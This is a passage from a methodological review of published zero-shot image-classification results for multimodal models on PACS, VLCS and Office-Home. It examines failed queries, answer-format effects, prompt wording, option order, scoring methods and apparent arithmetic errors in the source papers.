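| PACS | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 1,768 | 1,800 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

On Office-Home, Gemini leads GPT-4V by 3.3 points in answered-only accuracy but trails it by 3.9 points in all-query accuracy. Each difference is more than three standard errors, even if we treat the two results as independent samples, so a significance test would support either ranking, depending on the denominator. The ranking also reverses in the small sample, where 155 of Gemini's 161 answers and 160 of GPT-4V's 171 were correct. Gemini leads in answered-only accuracy, and GPT-4V leads when all 180 queries are counted.

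On PACS, Gemini still leads LLaVA when unanswered queries count as errors, but its lead shrinks from 1.1 points to two images, because LLaVA gave 32 wrong answers while Gemini gave 12 and failed to answer 18 times. On VLCS, Gemini is three points ahead of CLIP on answered queries but ten images behind it over all queries.

Which accuracy is fairer depends on why the queries failed. Han and colleagues give two kinds of reason. The first is usage limits, service faults and network problems, which are unrelated to the model's ability to recognise a kettle, and a tester could send the query again. The second is that the image may be too unusual for the model to respond to, and leaving out that image removes the kind of case that the test is meant to include.

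GPT-4V's results suggest the first kind of reason, at least for Office-Home. It failed on nine of 180 queries in the small sample and none of 1,800 in the large one. If the images had caused the failures, the large sample should have had about 90 at the same 5% rate. The service may have become more reliable, or the testers may have repeated failed queries.

Gemini left 142 Office-Home images unanswered, so its true accuracy lies between 0.849, if it would have got them all wrong, and 0.928, if it would have got them all right. It would have needed to answer half of them (71) correctly to match GPT-4V. That seems likely unless the missing images were much harder, since Gemini was right on 92% of the images it did answer. The ranking by all-query accuracy therefore isn't necessarily the better guide to what Gemini could recognise, though it does describe what a user would have received from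 a single attempt.

Recalculating accuracy from the counts also reveals arithmetic or copying errors. For GPT-4V on Office-Home, Han and colleagues print 0.889 where the counts give 0.888, a negligible difference. But on VLCS they print 0.888 beside 1,455 correct answers out of 1,799, which is 0.809.

Some testers try to prevent missing answers through the prompt. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to guess if uncertain and never to apologise, and allowed one reply per image with no retries. This makes the models behave more like CLIP, which always gives an answer. Llama 4 Scout always gave its most probable reply, but Gemini ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which adds randomness, so a second run could give different answers for the same images.

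### When a format failure looks like blindness

A model can recognise an object and still score close to zero if its replies aren't in the format the scoring program expects. Xu and colleagues found that InternVL3-2B scored 3.41% on Office-Home without further training. After training on the class labels from three domains, it scored 89.16% on the withheld domains. They attribute the low first score to the model's limited ability to follow instructions.

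The increase alone doesn't prove them right, because the training also adjusted the part of the model that processes images. The pattern of the zero-shot scores is better evidence. The scores ranged only from 2.70% to 3.79% across the four domains, and the lowest was on product pictures, the easiest domain for the larger InternVL3-8B.

On the animal pictures, the same small model scored 0.22%, far below the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. This suggests that most replies didn't contain an acceptable class name. The model could instead have systematically given wrong names from the list, but that is harder to believe across four camera locations.

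Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, the 2025 version of their study, tested 15 models and found several with the same problem:

| Model | PACS (chance 0.143) | Office-Home (chance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 0.690 | 0.000 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.723 | 0.003 |
| kosmos-2 | 0.792 | 0.000 |

All three models recognised most PACS images. Office-Home is harder, but confusing similar classes such as pen and pencil can't bring accuracy down to zero when the list also includes bicycles and beds. Even a model that answered "Bed" every time would score above zero. The list of 65 names may have been too long for these models, or they may have described the objects in their own words, but it is impossible to tell without the replies.

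A score near chance can have the same cause. LLaMA-Adapter V2 scored 0.197 on VLCS, where chance is 0.20, even though VLCS consists entirely of photographs and shares the classes dog and person with PACS. It would be odd for the model to recognize dogs in one benchmark but not the other.

Longer instructions can lower accuracy. For a set of medical and molecular tasks, Zhang and colleagues added the field of study, the expertise required and a description of each category to the prompt. They expected this to help models that had misunderstood the categories, but found negligible improvement. On one two-class task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.504 to 0.050 and MiniGPT-4's from 0.496 to zero. A model that understood nothing about molecules but always answered with one of the two classes should have stayed near 0.5, so the longer prompt probably led both models to reply without picking either.

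Even a valid reply can hide a format problem. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify ImageNet pictures by writing either the class name or its number from a list. LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family, scored 42.6% with names and 7.7% with numbers. All its numbers were on the list, so a check for unusable replies would have missed the problem. The model had apparently recognised many objects but failed to match them to the right numbers. For GPT-4o, the difference was only four points.

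### Prompt wording, option order and batches

Small changes of punctuation can have large effects too. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked seven models multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 48 question formats with the same meaning. They varied the option labels (A, a, 1 or I), the mark after the label, and the separator between options. On one dataset, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-lowest place to first when the format changed, with an accuracy difference of nearly 50 points. On another, the larger Qwen2.5-VL varied less across formats than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma-3 varied more (5.9 points against 3.9). GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on that dataset, depending on the format.

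They traced part of the effect to how models divide text into tokens. Some models join the bracket and letter in "(A)" into a single token, so the letter they have to write never appears separately in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was about 43 points lower in formats where this happened, while Gemma-3, which always keeps the letter separate, had the smallest variation of the seven models. Han and colleagues' prompt avoids this problem because its choices have no letters and the model writes the class name. Nobody has run all 48 formats on PACS, VLCS or Office-Home, and the effect there could be much smaller.

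The order of the options can also affect accuracy if a model tends to choose, say, the first one. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), reversing the options raised one large model's accuracy by nine points on a jigsaw task, though reordering never overturned the study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues report that the order of the categories had no significant effect in their tests. The two results may be compatible, since a model is more likely to choose by position when it can't identify the answer from the picture.

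*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tamba that fits this explanation. Tamba tested four text-only language models with the answer options in every possible order and could detect a preference for certain positions only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there were too few errors to reveal a preference. If image questions work the same way, order effects would be almost undetectable on PACS, where the best models score above 98%, but could still matter on VLCS and Office-Home.

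A tester can cancel a model's preference for one position by asking each question several times and rotating the options, as Rosenthal and colleagues did. PACS has seven classes, so this would have taken seven queries per image, or 12,600 queries for 1,800 images. At the limit of 500 queries a day on one account, that would have taken 25 days, and Office-Home would have taken about 234. Shuffling the list again for every image needs no extra queries. It spreads the errors caused by a position preference over the classes but doesn't remove them.

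Testers sometimes save money by sending several pictures in one request, which can raise or lower the score. Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one picture per request to 27.2% with ten. GPT-4o performed well with ten pictures in random order, but when all ten belonged to the same class, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% because it tended to give every picture in a request the same label. Benchmarks often store their images in one folder per class, so a tester who sends them in folder order could accidentally inflate the score.

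### The number and choice of options

A question is easier when the wrong options are few and obviously wrong. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same sample of 625 ImageNet pictures with three ways of choosing the answer options. It scored 99.6% when given the correct class and three others chosen at random, 90.7% when the three others were classes that another model often confused with the correct one, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes.

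PACS resembles the first of these tests because its seven classes are very different from one another, which partly explains the high scores on it. If "wolf", "donkey" and "violin" were added to the list, the model would misclassify some of the pictures it now gets right. Office-Home is closer to the other two tests, although its 65 class names still fit easily into a prompt.

Han and colleagues thought in 2023 that a prompt listing 1,000 classes would be impractical. Newer models accept one, but they don't always keep to it. The table gives results from Kisel and colleagues for 31,250 ImageNet pictures, scored in three ways against the original labels (all figures in per cent):

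| Model | Replies not on the list | List, exact match | List, nearest name | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |

Exact matching counts every reply outside the list as wrong. The "nearest name" method converts such a reply to a vector with a text encoder and replaces it with the class name whose vector is closest, much as CLIP matches images with texts. This method assigned the correct class to about a third of these replies from GPT-4o and almost 39% of those from Qwen3-VL. It assigned the rest to a wrong class, either because the model had misclassified the image or because the nearest name wasn't the right one.

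There is also a way to prevent stray replies altogether. The tester calculates how probable the model finds each class name as a reply and takes the most probable. If the name of class $k$ consists of the tokens $t_{k,1}, t_{k,2}, \dots$, and $x$ is the image and $q$ the prompt, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_j \log P(t_{k,j} \mid x, q, t_{k,1},\dots,t_{k,j-1}).$$

A generative model scored like this always returns a valid class, as CLIP does. Kisel and colleagues note that the method, which Yuhui Zhang and others introduced in 2024, takes 1,000 times as long as a direct reply when there are 1,000 classes. For PACS it would take about seven times as long, which is manageable. The method only works if the tester has access to the model's probabilities.

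### Answers without a list

In open-ended testing, the model names what it sees without a list of classes, which is closer to ordinary use. The tester must then match the reply to a class. Earlier studies often checked whether the class name appeared in the reply, and found that models did worse without a list than with one. Kisel and colleagues used the nearest-name method instead, and two of the four models in their table did better without the list. LLaVA-OneVision gained almost 19 points over exact matching, while GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 lost between four and five points.

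The open-ended prompt included a few example answers to show how specific a name should be, so these results aren't strictly zero-shot. Without such a hint, a model might correctly call a dog an "animal" or a "spaniel". Kisel and colleagues also chose, for each model, the text encoder that gave it the highest open-ended accuracy. They based that choice on the test results, which probably raised the scores a little.

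The scoring method changes which model scores higher. InternVL3.5 is 0.3 points ahead of Qwen3-VL with exact matching, but Qwen3-VL is 2.4 points ahead with nearest-name matching and 9.5 points ahead without a list. InternVL3.5 almost always answers with a name from the list, so a more lenient method can add little to its accuracy.

A tester can also accept more than one correct answer. Kisel and colleagues had people label every listed object in each picture, counted any of those labels as correct, and treated "notebook computer" and "laptop" as the same class. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. Part of the increase is artificial, because they counted any answer as correct for the 4.3% of pictures that showed no listed object. Accepting several labels would also suit Office-Home, which has overlapping classes such as Computer and Laptop.

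Rosenthal and colleagues used another language model to judge whether open-ended replies were correct. They compared the resulting ranking of the seven models with the multiple-choice ranking, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The value of $\tau$ was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third, where the two rankings were almost unrelated. The judge may have made mistakes, and it came from the same family as some of the models it judged.

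## The accuracies reported from 2023 to 2026

Most zero-shot models tested between 2023 and early 2026 correctly classified 96% to 99% of the images in PACS, 80% to 86% in VLCS, and 70% to 92% in Office-Home. These figures come mainly from three evaluations, whose results are nearly the same on PACS and differ by a few percentage points on Office-Home. On VLCS, two of the evaluations differ by 12 points for the same model, and GPT-4's accuracy was only 53.1% in one.

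The table shows all the models that Han and colleagues tested, some of the 15 in the 2025 version of Zhang and colleagues' study, and the untrained models from Xu and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 96.1 | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 98.2 | 85.2 | 70.3 |
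| Han and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4V (gpt-4-vision-preview) | 96.9 | 80.9 (printed as 88.8) | 88.8 |
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | Gemini Pro Vision | 99.3 | 83.8 | 92.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 97.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 98.0 | 97.5 | 73.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2-VL | 98.1 | 94.9 | 75.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini-1.5 | 99.3 | 84.9 | 92.3 |
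| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 | 98.0 | 53.1 | 87.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3 | 97.9 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | InternVL3-8B | 96.3 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | 97.8 | 85.4 | 90.1 |

Some of these names cover several models. Xu and colleagues' 2025 results table lists Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 only by family name, though Claude 3 came in three sizes and Gemini 1.5 in more than one. The table also lists GPT-4o without a date, though OpenAI released several versions of it from May 2024 onwards. LLaVA and CLIP are easier to identify because their 2025 scores are the same as in the 2024 version of the study, where Zhang and colleagues list the exact versions.

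How newer models compare with CLIP depends on the size of the CLIP model used. On Office-Home, GPT-4V beat the smaller ViT-B/16 by 11 points in Han and colleagues' test. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 results, it scored 84.8%, slightly below the 85.4% of the larger ViT-L/14-336.

Generative models can do worse than much simpler contrastive ones. LLaVA trails CLIP on Office-Home by 7.5 points in one study and 11.8 in the other. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research with similar results, in which generative models scored below their own image encoders on ImageNet and on flower and car datasets. Newer models of modest size have narrowed the gap. InternVL3-8B, from 2025, scores about 15 points higher than Han and colleagues reported for the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B.

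### The same models in two studies

Han and colleagues' study and the 2024 version of Zhang and colleagues' study include the same versions of three models. The prompts are nearly identical because Zhang and colleagues based theirs on Han and colleagues'. Each cell below gives Han and colleagues' accuracy and then Zhang and colleagues', in per cent.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
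| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 98.2 / 98.0 | 85.2 / 97.5 | 70.3 / 73.6 |
| GPT-4V | 96.9 / 96.9 | 80.9 / 87.2 | 88.8 / 84.8 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 99.3 / 98.7 | 83.8 / 83.2 | 92.2 / 89.7 |

The PACS results replicate well, with no difference above 0.6 points. On Office-Home the differences range from 2.5 to 4.0 points and vary in direction. If Zhang and colleagues had also used 1,800 images, the four-point difference for GPT-4V would be about 3.6 standard errors, too large to attribute to sampling. Failed queries could explain some of the disagreement. The 89.7% reported for Gemini falls between its accuracy on answered queries (92.2%) and on all queries (84.9%) in Han and colleagues' test.

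Zhang and colleagues (2024) report their model versions, datasets and prompts, but not how many images they tested each model on or how they handled failed queries. BLIP-2, an open generative model, has a reported accuracy of 1.000 on PACS, which suggests that some samples were small. On all 9,991 images, that score would allow at most four errors, though the benchmark contains ambiguous sketches and some wrong labels. A model with 98% accuracy would classify 100 images without error in about 13% of attempts, but 500 images in only about one attempt in 24,000.

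Xu and colleagues' results differ from the others in two further ways. They average the four domain accuracies, whereas Han and colleagues pool their sampled images. They also ask what type of object is "in this photo", even when the picture is a drawing. Their accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16 are within a point of Han and colleagues' on PACS and VLCS, but 4.2 points higher on Office-Home. Sampling error in Han and colleagues' Office-Home figure is only about two points either way, so the wording of the class texts or the weighting of the domains probably contributed to the gap.

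### GPT-4V on VLCS: 88.8% or 80.9%

Han and colleagues print an accuracy of 88.8% for GPT-4V on VLCS, the highest of the four models they tested. But their count of 1,455 correct answers gives 80.9%, which would place GPT-4V third, level with CLIP.

Either GPT-4V's count of correct answers on VLCS or its accuracy could be a copying error. The count, 1,455, is the same as CLIP's, so someone may have copied it from CLIP's row. Two models with similar accuracy would have the same count only about 2% of the time. If the count is wrong and the accuracy is right, GPT-4V got about 1,598 images right. Alternatively, the accuracy, 0.888, may have been copied from the neighbouring Office-Home column, where GPT-4V's counts give 0.888 but the printed figure is 0.889.

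The other runs mostly support 80.9%. In Han and colleagues' small sample, GPT-4V gave 141 correct answers out of 177, or 79.7%. If its true accuracy were 88.8%, that result would be almost four standard errors too low. When they added random noise to the images, GPT-4V scored 81.0% on VLCS. The noise changed its accuracy by less than two points on PACS and Office-Home, and changed CLIP's and LLaVA's accuracy on VLCS by less than one point, so it would be odd if it had lowered GPT-4V's accuracy on VLCS alone by almost eight points, from 88.8%.

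There is some evidence for the higher figure. Zhang and colleagues' 87.2% for the same model is much closer to it. The test on images that CLIP had misclassified also fits it slightly better. If $e$ is CLIP's error rate, $b$ is GPT-4V's accuracy on the images CLIP got wrong, and $a$ is its accuracy on the rest, then GPT-4V's overall accuracy is

$$p = (1-e)\,a + e\,b.$$

On VLCS, CLIP misclassified 19.2% of the images ($e$ = 0.192), and GPT-4V classified 65.1% of those correctly ($b$ = 0.651). GPT-4V's accuracy on the images CLIP got right ($a$) must then be about 0.85 to give an overall accuracy of 0.809, or 0.94 to give 0.888. LLaVA's $a$, calculated the same way, is 0.93. If 0.809 is correct, GPT-4V was clearly better than LLaVA on the images CLIP got wrong (65.1% against 51.7%) but clearly worse on the images CLIP got right. This is possible on VLCS, where one image can show several of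 the classes.

The lower figure seems more likely, since the count and two other runs support it, but it isn't certain. Han and colleagues released their test cases and code, so someone could get better evidence than this arithmetic by rescoring GPT-4V's original answers or repeating the test with a model that OpenAI still offers.

### GPT-4 at 53.1% and LLaVA at 97.5%

Zhang and colleagues' VLCS results contain larger anomalies. Between the two versions of their study, they replaced GPT-4V with a model listed as GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 96.9% to 98.0% on PACS and from 84.8% to 87.0% on Office-Home, but fell from 87.2% to 53.1% on VLCS. Accuracy did not fall by more than seven points on any of the other eight datasets in the same table.

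GPT-4's eleven accuracies, including the 0.531, average exactly the 0.709 given in the table, so the 0.531 was there when someone calculated the average and isn't a simple misprint in one cell. The table has at least one other mistake, because it gives Qwen2-VL's average as 0.526 although its eleven scores average 0.661. The prose also wasn't fully updated. It gives GPT-4's accuracy on another benchmark, DomainNet, as 74.8%, which was GPT-4V's score in 2024, while the table has 78.4%.

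The main text of the 2025 version has no discussion of the 53.1%. If GPT-4 was really about as accurate as GPT-4V, roughly 39% of the images must have produced no usable answer or been scored wrongly. Refusals are one possible cause, because "person" is a VLCS class and OpenAI's models sometimes decline to discuss people in photographs. But PACS has the same class and includes photographs of people, and GPT-4 scored 98.0% there. Refusals could lower accuracy less on PACS, where most of the people are drawn or painted, but a difference this large would be surprising.

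LLaVA's 97.5% is as hard to explain as GPT-4's 53.1%. Han and colleagues measured 85.2% for the same version of LLaVA, with a sampling margin of 1.6 points. A score of 97.5% would also require almost perfect agreement with VLCS's labels, some of which are wrong or name only one of several objects in the picture. Even networks trained on labels from three of the four VLCS collections usually score between 77% and 87% on the fourth.

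Five other open generative models in the 2025 table have similarly high VLCS scores, from 93.7% for BLIP-2 to 97.2% for mPLUG-Owl. The three commercial models score 53.1%, 83.1% and 84.9%. The two groups are about equal on PACS, and each commercial model beats all of these six open models on Office-Home, so general ability doesn't explain the open models' lead on VLCS.

One possible explanation is that the open models were tested on easier images, for example mostly the single, centred objects of Caltech101. Another is lenient scoring. The prompt tells the model to explain its answer after giving it. If a program searched the whole reply for the correct label, it would accept many wrong answers on street scenes, where models tend to mention several objects in their explanations. This would matter less on PACS, where each picture has one main object. Lenient scoring would also be consistent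 with CLIP's low score, since CLIP writes no explanation.

The published examples count against lenient scoring, though. For a PACS photograph of a house, LLaVA answered "dog", then described a large brick house and called it the main subject. Zhang and colleagues present this as a wrong prediction, so they judged it by the answer line, at least in that case. Neither explanation accounts for MiniGPT-4, which is also an open generative model but scored only 75.0% on VLCS.

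CLIP's 73.4% is also doubtful. The smaller CLIP model scored 80.8% and 81.7% in the other two studies, and a passage in the 2024 version itself puts CLIP above 80%. The cause of all these differences is unknown. Excluding Zhang and colleagues' VLCS results for CLIP, GPT-4 and the open generative models, nearly all the zero-shot VLCS scores in the opening table fall between 80.8% and 85.7%. This range is narrow for models that are years apart and differ by up to 22 points on Office-Home.

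### Zero-shot models against trained ones

Han and colleagues present GPT-4V's results as far better than those of traditional domain-generalisation methods. They compare GPT-4V with published DomainBed results, where plain training (ERM) scores 84.2% on PACS, 77.3% on VLCS and 67.6% on Office-Home. These scores are close to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM figures but come from a different set of runs. GPT-4V beats ERM by 12.7 points on PACS and 21.2 on Office-Home. On VLCS, it leads by 11.5 points using the printed accuracy, but by only 3.6 using the accuracy calculated from the counts.

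In this comparison, GPT-4V should be at a disadvantage because it had no training on the benchmark, but it learned from far more data than the ResNet-50 networks used for the DomainBed results. Methods that start from CLIP and train on the source domains allow a fairer test. The table gives all figures in per cent. Xu and colleagues collected them, except those for ERM.

| Method | Starting model | Trained on source domains | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
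|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | yes | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 |
| RES | ResNet-50 | yes | 90.0 | 79.8 | 71.8 |
| CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | no | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| CoOp | CLIP ViT-B/16 | yes | 96.2 | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| CLIP-LoRA | CLIP ViT-B/16 | yes | 97.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| DGCLDTP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | yes | 97.0 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-8B | no | 96.3 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| RD-MLDG | InternVL3-8B | yes | 98.1 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
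| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | no | 97.8 | 85.4 | 90.1 |

On PACS, zero-shot CLIP scores 12.0 points higher than a ResNet-50 trained with ERM, and on Office-Home it scores 14.4 points higher. These gains equal almost all of GPT-4V's lead over the same ResNet-50 on PACS and about two thirds of its lead on Office-Home. They may not come entirely from CLIP's pretraining data, because its network design also differs from ResNet-50's. The zero-shot method can't explain them, because training on the source domains usually helps models that start from CLIP.

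DGCLDTP, a 2025 method that trains CLIP with varied text prompts, gains 0.8 points on PACS, 3.1 on VLCS and 5.7 on Office-Home over untrained CLIP. It practically ties with GPT-4V on PACS and is 1.2 points behind on Office-Home. On VLCS, it is 3.9 points ahead of GPT-4V if the count is right, but 4.0 points behind if the printed accuracy, which is doubtful, is right. The claim that GPT-4V beats trained methods on all three benchmarks therefore doesn't hold against DGCLDTP.

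GPT-4o's results are stronger evidence for zero-shot models, because it beats DGCLDTP on all three benchmarks, by 0.8, 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. But GPT-4o is newer and probably much larger than CLIP, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of training on the benchmark. Another CLIP-era method, SIMPLE+ from 2023, scored 99.0% on PACS, above GPT-4o's 97.8%.

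Training can also lower accuracy. CoOp replaces the hand-written words around each class name with numbers learned from the source domains. This raised CLIP's accuracy on Office-Home by 1.9 points but lowered it on VLCS by 4.1, perhaps because CoOp learned patterns in the three training datasets that didn't hold in the fourth.

The cleanest comparison uses InternVL3-8B with and without training. On Office-Home, its accuracy rose from 85.1% zero-shot to 89.4% on the withheld domains when Xu and colleagues trained it on class labels alone. Their full method, RD-MLDG, reached 91.7%. It first trains the model to name the class directly and, at the same time, to reproduce written explanations by GPT-4o that lead to a class. The model then writes its own explanations for the training images and is trained on those that end in the correct label, a step the researchers repeat three times.

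RD-MLDG also improved on untrained InternVL3-8B by 1.9 points on PACS and 1.4 on VLCS, and it scored higher than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. However, some of its training material came from GPT-4o, so the two models aren't independent. The paper's headline averages, 86.9% for RD-MLDG and 83.5% for GPT-4o, include a fourth benchmark of animal photographs on which RD-MLDG leads by ten points. On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home alone, the averages are 92.3% and 91.1%.

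Some of the 4.3 points that InternVL3-8B gained from labels alone may have come from learning the benchmark's labeling conventions, which have little to do with style. Training on the other domains of Office-Home shows a model how the dataset's makers used labels such as "Computer" and "Monitor", whereas a zero-shot model has to guess. Testing the model against labels that accept every reasonable answer would help to separate the effect of learning these conventions from that of adapting to style.

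Xu and colleagues trained InternVL3-2B on one Office-Home domain and tested it on the other three. Averaged over the four choices of training domain, accuracy was 89.4%, against 62.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They present the lead as evidence that training on reasoning transfers well. However, CLIP without further training scores 82.0% on the same four domains, 20 points above that earlier method, so most of the lead could come from a stronger starting model.

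Zhang and colleagues compare the models they tested with the best earlier results, which were 99.0% on PACS, 85.5% on VLCS and 90.6% on Office-Home. They conclude that zero-shot performance approaches or even surpasses these results. Many models do come close on PACS, but only Gemini-1.5 and BLIP-2, with its unlikely perfect score, exceed the earlier best. On Office-Home, only Gemini-1.5 of the 15 models exceeds it. Six models exceed it on VLCS, all of them open generative models from the group with the unexplained high scores.

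VLCS is also the benchmark where web-scale pretraining has changed accuracy least. GGA, a 2025 method that uses ResNet-50, scored 79.9% there, within two points of zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. GPT-4V scored 80.9%, one point above GGA, which is less than GPT-4V's sampling margin. On Office-Home, GGA scored 68.5%, about 20 points below GPT-4V.

### How old the tested models are

Even the February 2026 study tested models that were no longer new. InternVL3 was released in April 2025, and the first version of GPT-4o in May 2024. None of the three evaluations reports results on these benchmarks for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-VL or any Claude model after Claude 3, so the companies and model families that ranked highest may no longer lead.

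Earlier replacements suggest where newer models might gain. Between the two versions of Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini Pro Vision gave way to Gemini-1.5 and Qwen-VL to Qwen2-VL. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Replacement | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision to Gemini-1.5 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Qwen-VL to Qwen2-VL | +1.7 | +0.6 | +11.5 |

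Both families improved most on Office-Home, where the older Qwen model had the most room to improve. PACS leaves little room for further progress, since Gemini-1.5 already scores 99.3%. A model that made half as many errors as GPT-4o would score 1.1 points higher than it on PACS, 4.9 higher on Office-Home and 7.3 higher on VLCS. It would reach 92.7% on VLCS, well above the 87.0% that RD-MLDG reached after training on the benchmark's own labels. Before treating such a high score as evidence of better recognition, researchers would need to check for favourable image selection, lenient scoring and test images in the model's training data.

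## Where accuracy falls, and why

Most of CLIP's errors on PACS are on sketches. Its errors on VLCS come mainly from LabelMe and SUN09, two collections of everyday scenes, and its worst domain on Office-Home is clip art. Style explains part of the loss on sketches and clip art, but clip art is also much harder with 65 classes to choose from than with seven. On VLCS, the main difficulty seems to be that many pictures show more than one of the listed objects.

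### Accuracy by domain

Cho, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *PromptStyler*, report zero-shot accuracy by domain for three CLIP models of increasing strength. These are their results on PACS and VLCS with the text "a photo of a [class]" (accuracies in per cent, gaps in percentage points):

| Domain | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photo | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
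| PACS: cartoon | 93.3 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| PACS: art painting | 90.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| PACS: sketch | 79.3 | 88.2 | 95.5 |
| **PACS domain gap** | 20.1 | 11.7 | 4.4 |
| VLCS: Caltech101 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| VLCS: PASCAL VOC 2007 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| VLCS: SUN09 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 72.9 |
| VLCS: LabelMe | 65.0 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| **VLCS domain gap** | 34.4 | 31.0 | 29.0 |

Applying the ViT-B/16 accuracies to all 9,991 PACS images gives about 544 errors, of which about 464 (85%) are on sketches. The larger ViT-L/14 removes most of these errors but hardly any of those on VLCS. There, it gains two points on LabelMe but loses almost as much on SUN09, and both networks average 82.4%.

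On Office-Home, Xu and colleagues give the same breakdown for two generative models:

| Model | Art | Clipart | Product | Real-World | Domain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 22.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.2 | 73.8 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81.95 | 78.26 | 91.91 | 88.27 | 13.65 |
| GPT-4o | 87.10 | 85.36 | 95.20 | 92.82 | 9.84 |

On Office-Home, GPT-4o's average accuracy is 3.2 points higher than CLIP ViT-L/14's, and nearly all of the difference comes from clip art, where GPT-4o leads by 11.6 points. GPT-4o is 2.2 points ahead on product pictures, level on art and slightly behind on real-world photographs. InternVL3-8B also beats CLIP ViT-L/14 on clip art, but is about five points behind it on both art and real-world photographs. The averages are therefore a poor guide for choosing between these models for ordinary photographs.

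### The images that CLIP gets wrong

Han and colleagues also tested models on images that CLIP ViT-B/16 had misclassified, 173 from PACS and 180 from each of the other benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy on these images, with accuracy on the random sample of about 1,800 in brackets. Both figures exclude unanswered queries.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.1 (98.2) | 51.7 (85.2) | 40.6 (70.3) |
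| GPT-4V | 73.2 (96.9) | 65.1 (80.9) | 77.4 (88.8) |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 84.8 (99.3) | 65.0 (83.8) | 86.0 (92.2) |

CLIP scores zero on this subset because Han and colleagues selected only images that CLIP got wrong. They say GPT-4V beats both CLIP and LLaVA on almost all such subsets by a significant margin, but any model that gets a single image right beats CLIP. GPT-4V would have scored zero if they had selected its errors instead.

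Accuracy on the images CLIP misclassified can be misleading, as it is for the medical dataset Camelyon17. The task is to say whether tissue contains a tumour. GPT-4V got 51.3% of a random sample of images right, about the same as guessing, but it got all 157 of CLIP's errors right. The most likely explanation is that CLIP nearly always gave one answer and GPT-4V nearly always gave the other.

The subset can still show whether models fail on the same images. If a model's errors were unrelated to CLIP's, it would be as accurate on these images as on a random sample. All three models are much less accurate, so many of the same images are hard for them.

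Another reason LLaVA might share CLIP's errors is that it contains a CLIP image encoder (a larger one than the ViT-B/16 that Han and colleagues used to select the images). If the encoder were the main cause, LLaVA's error rate should rise by a larger factor on the subset than the other models' error rates. On Office-Home, LLaVA's error rate doubles from 29.7% to 59.4%, but so does GPT-4V's, from 11.2% to 22.6%. The VLCS results fit the explanation better, since LLaVA's error rate more than triples while the other two roughly double. On PACS, Gemini has the largest relative increase. The evidence that LLaVA inherits CLIP's mistakes is therefore mixed, and a better test would check whether it gives the same wrong answer as CLIP.

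We can also estimate how many images two models both get wrong. If $e$ is CLIP's error rate and $b$ is another model's accuracy on CLIP's errors, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e\,(1-b).$$

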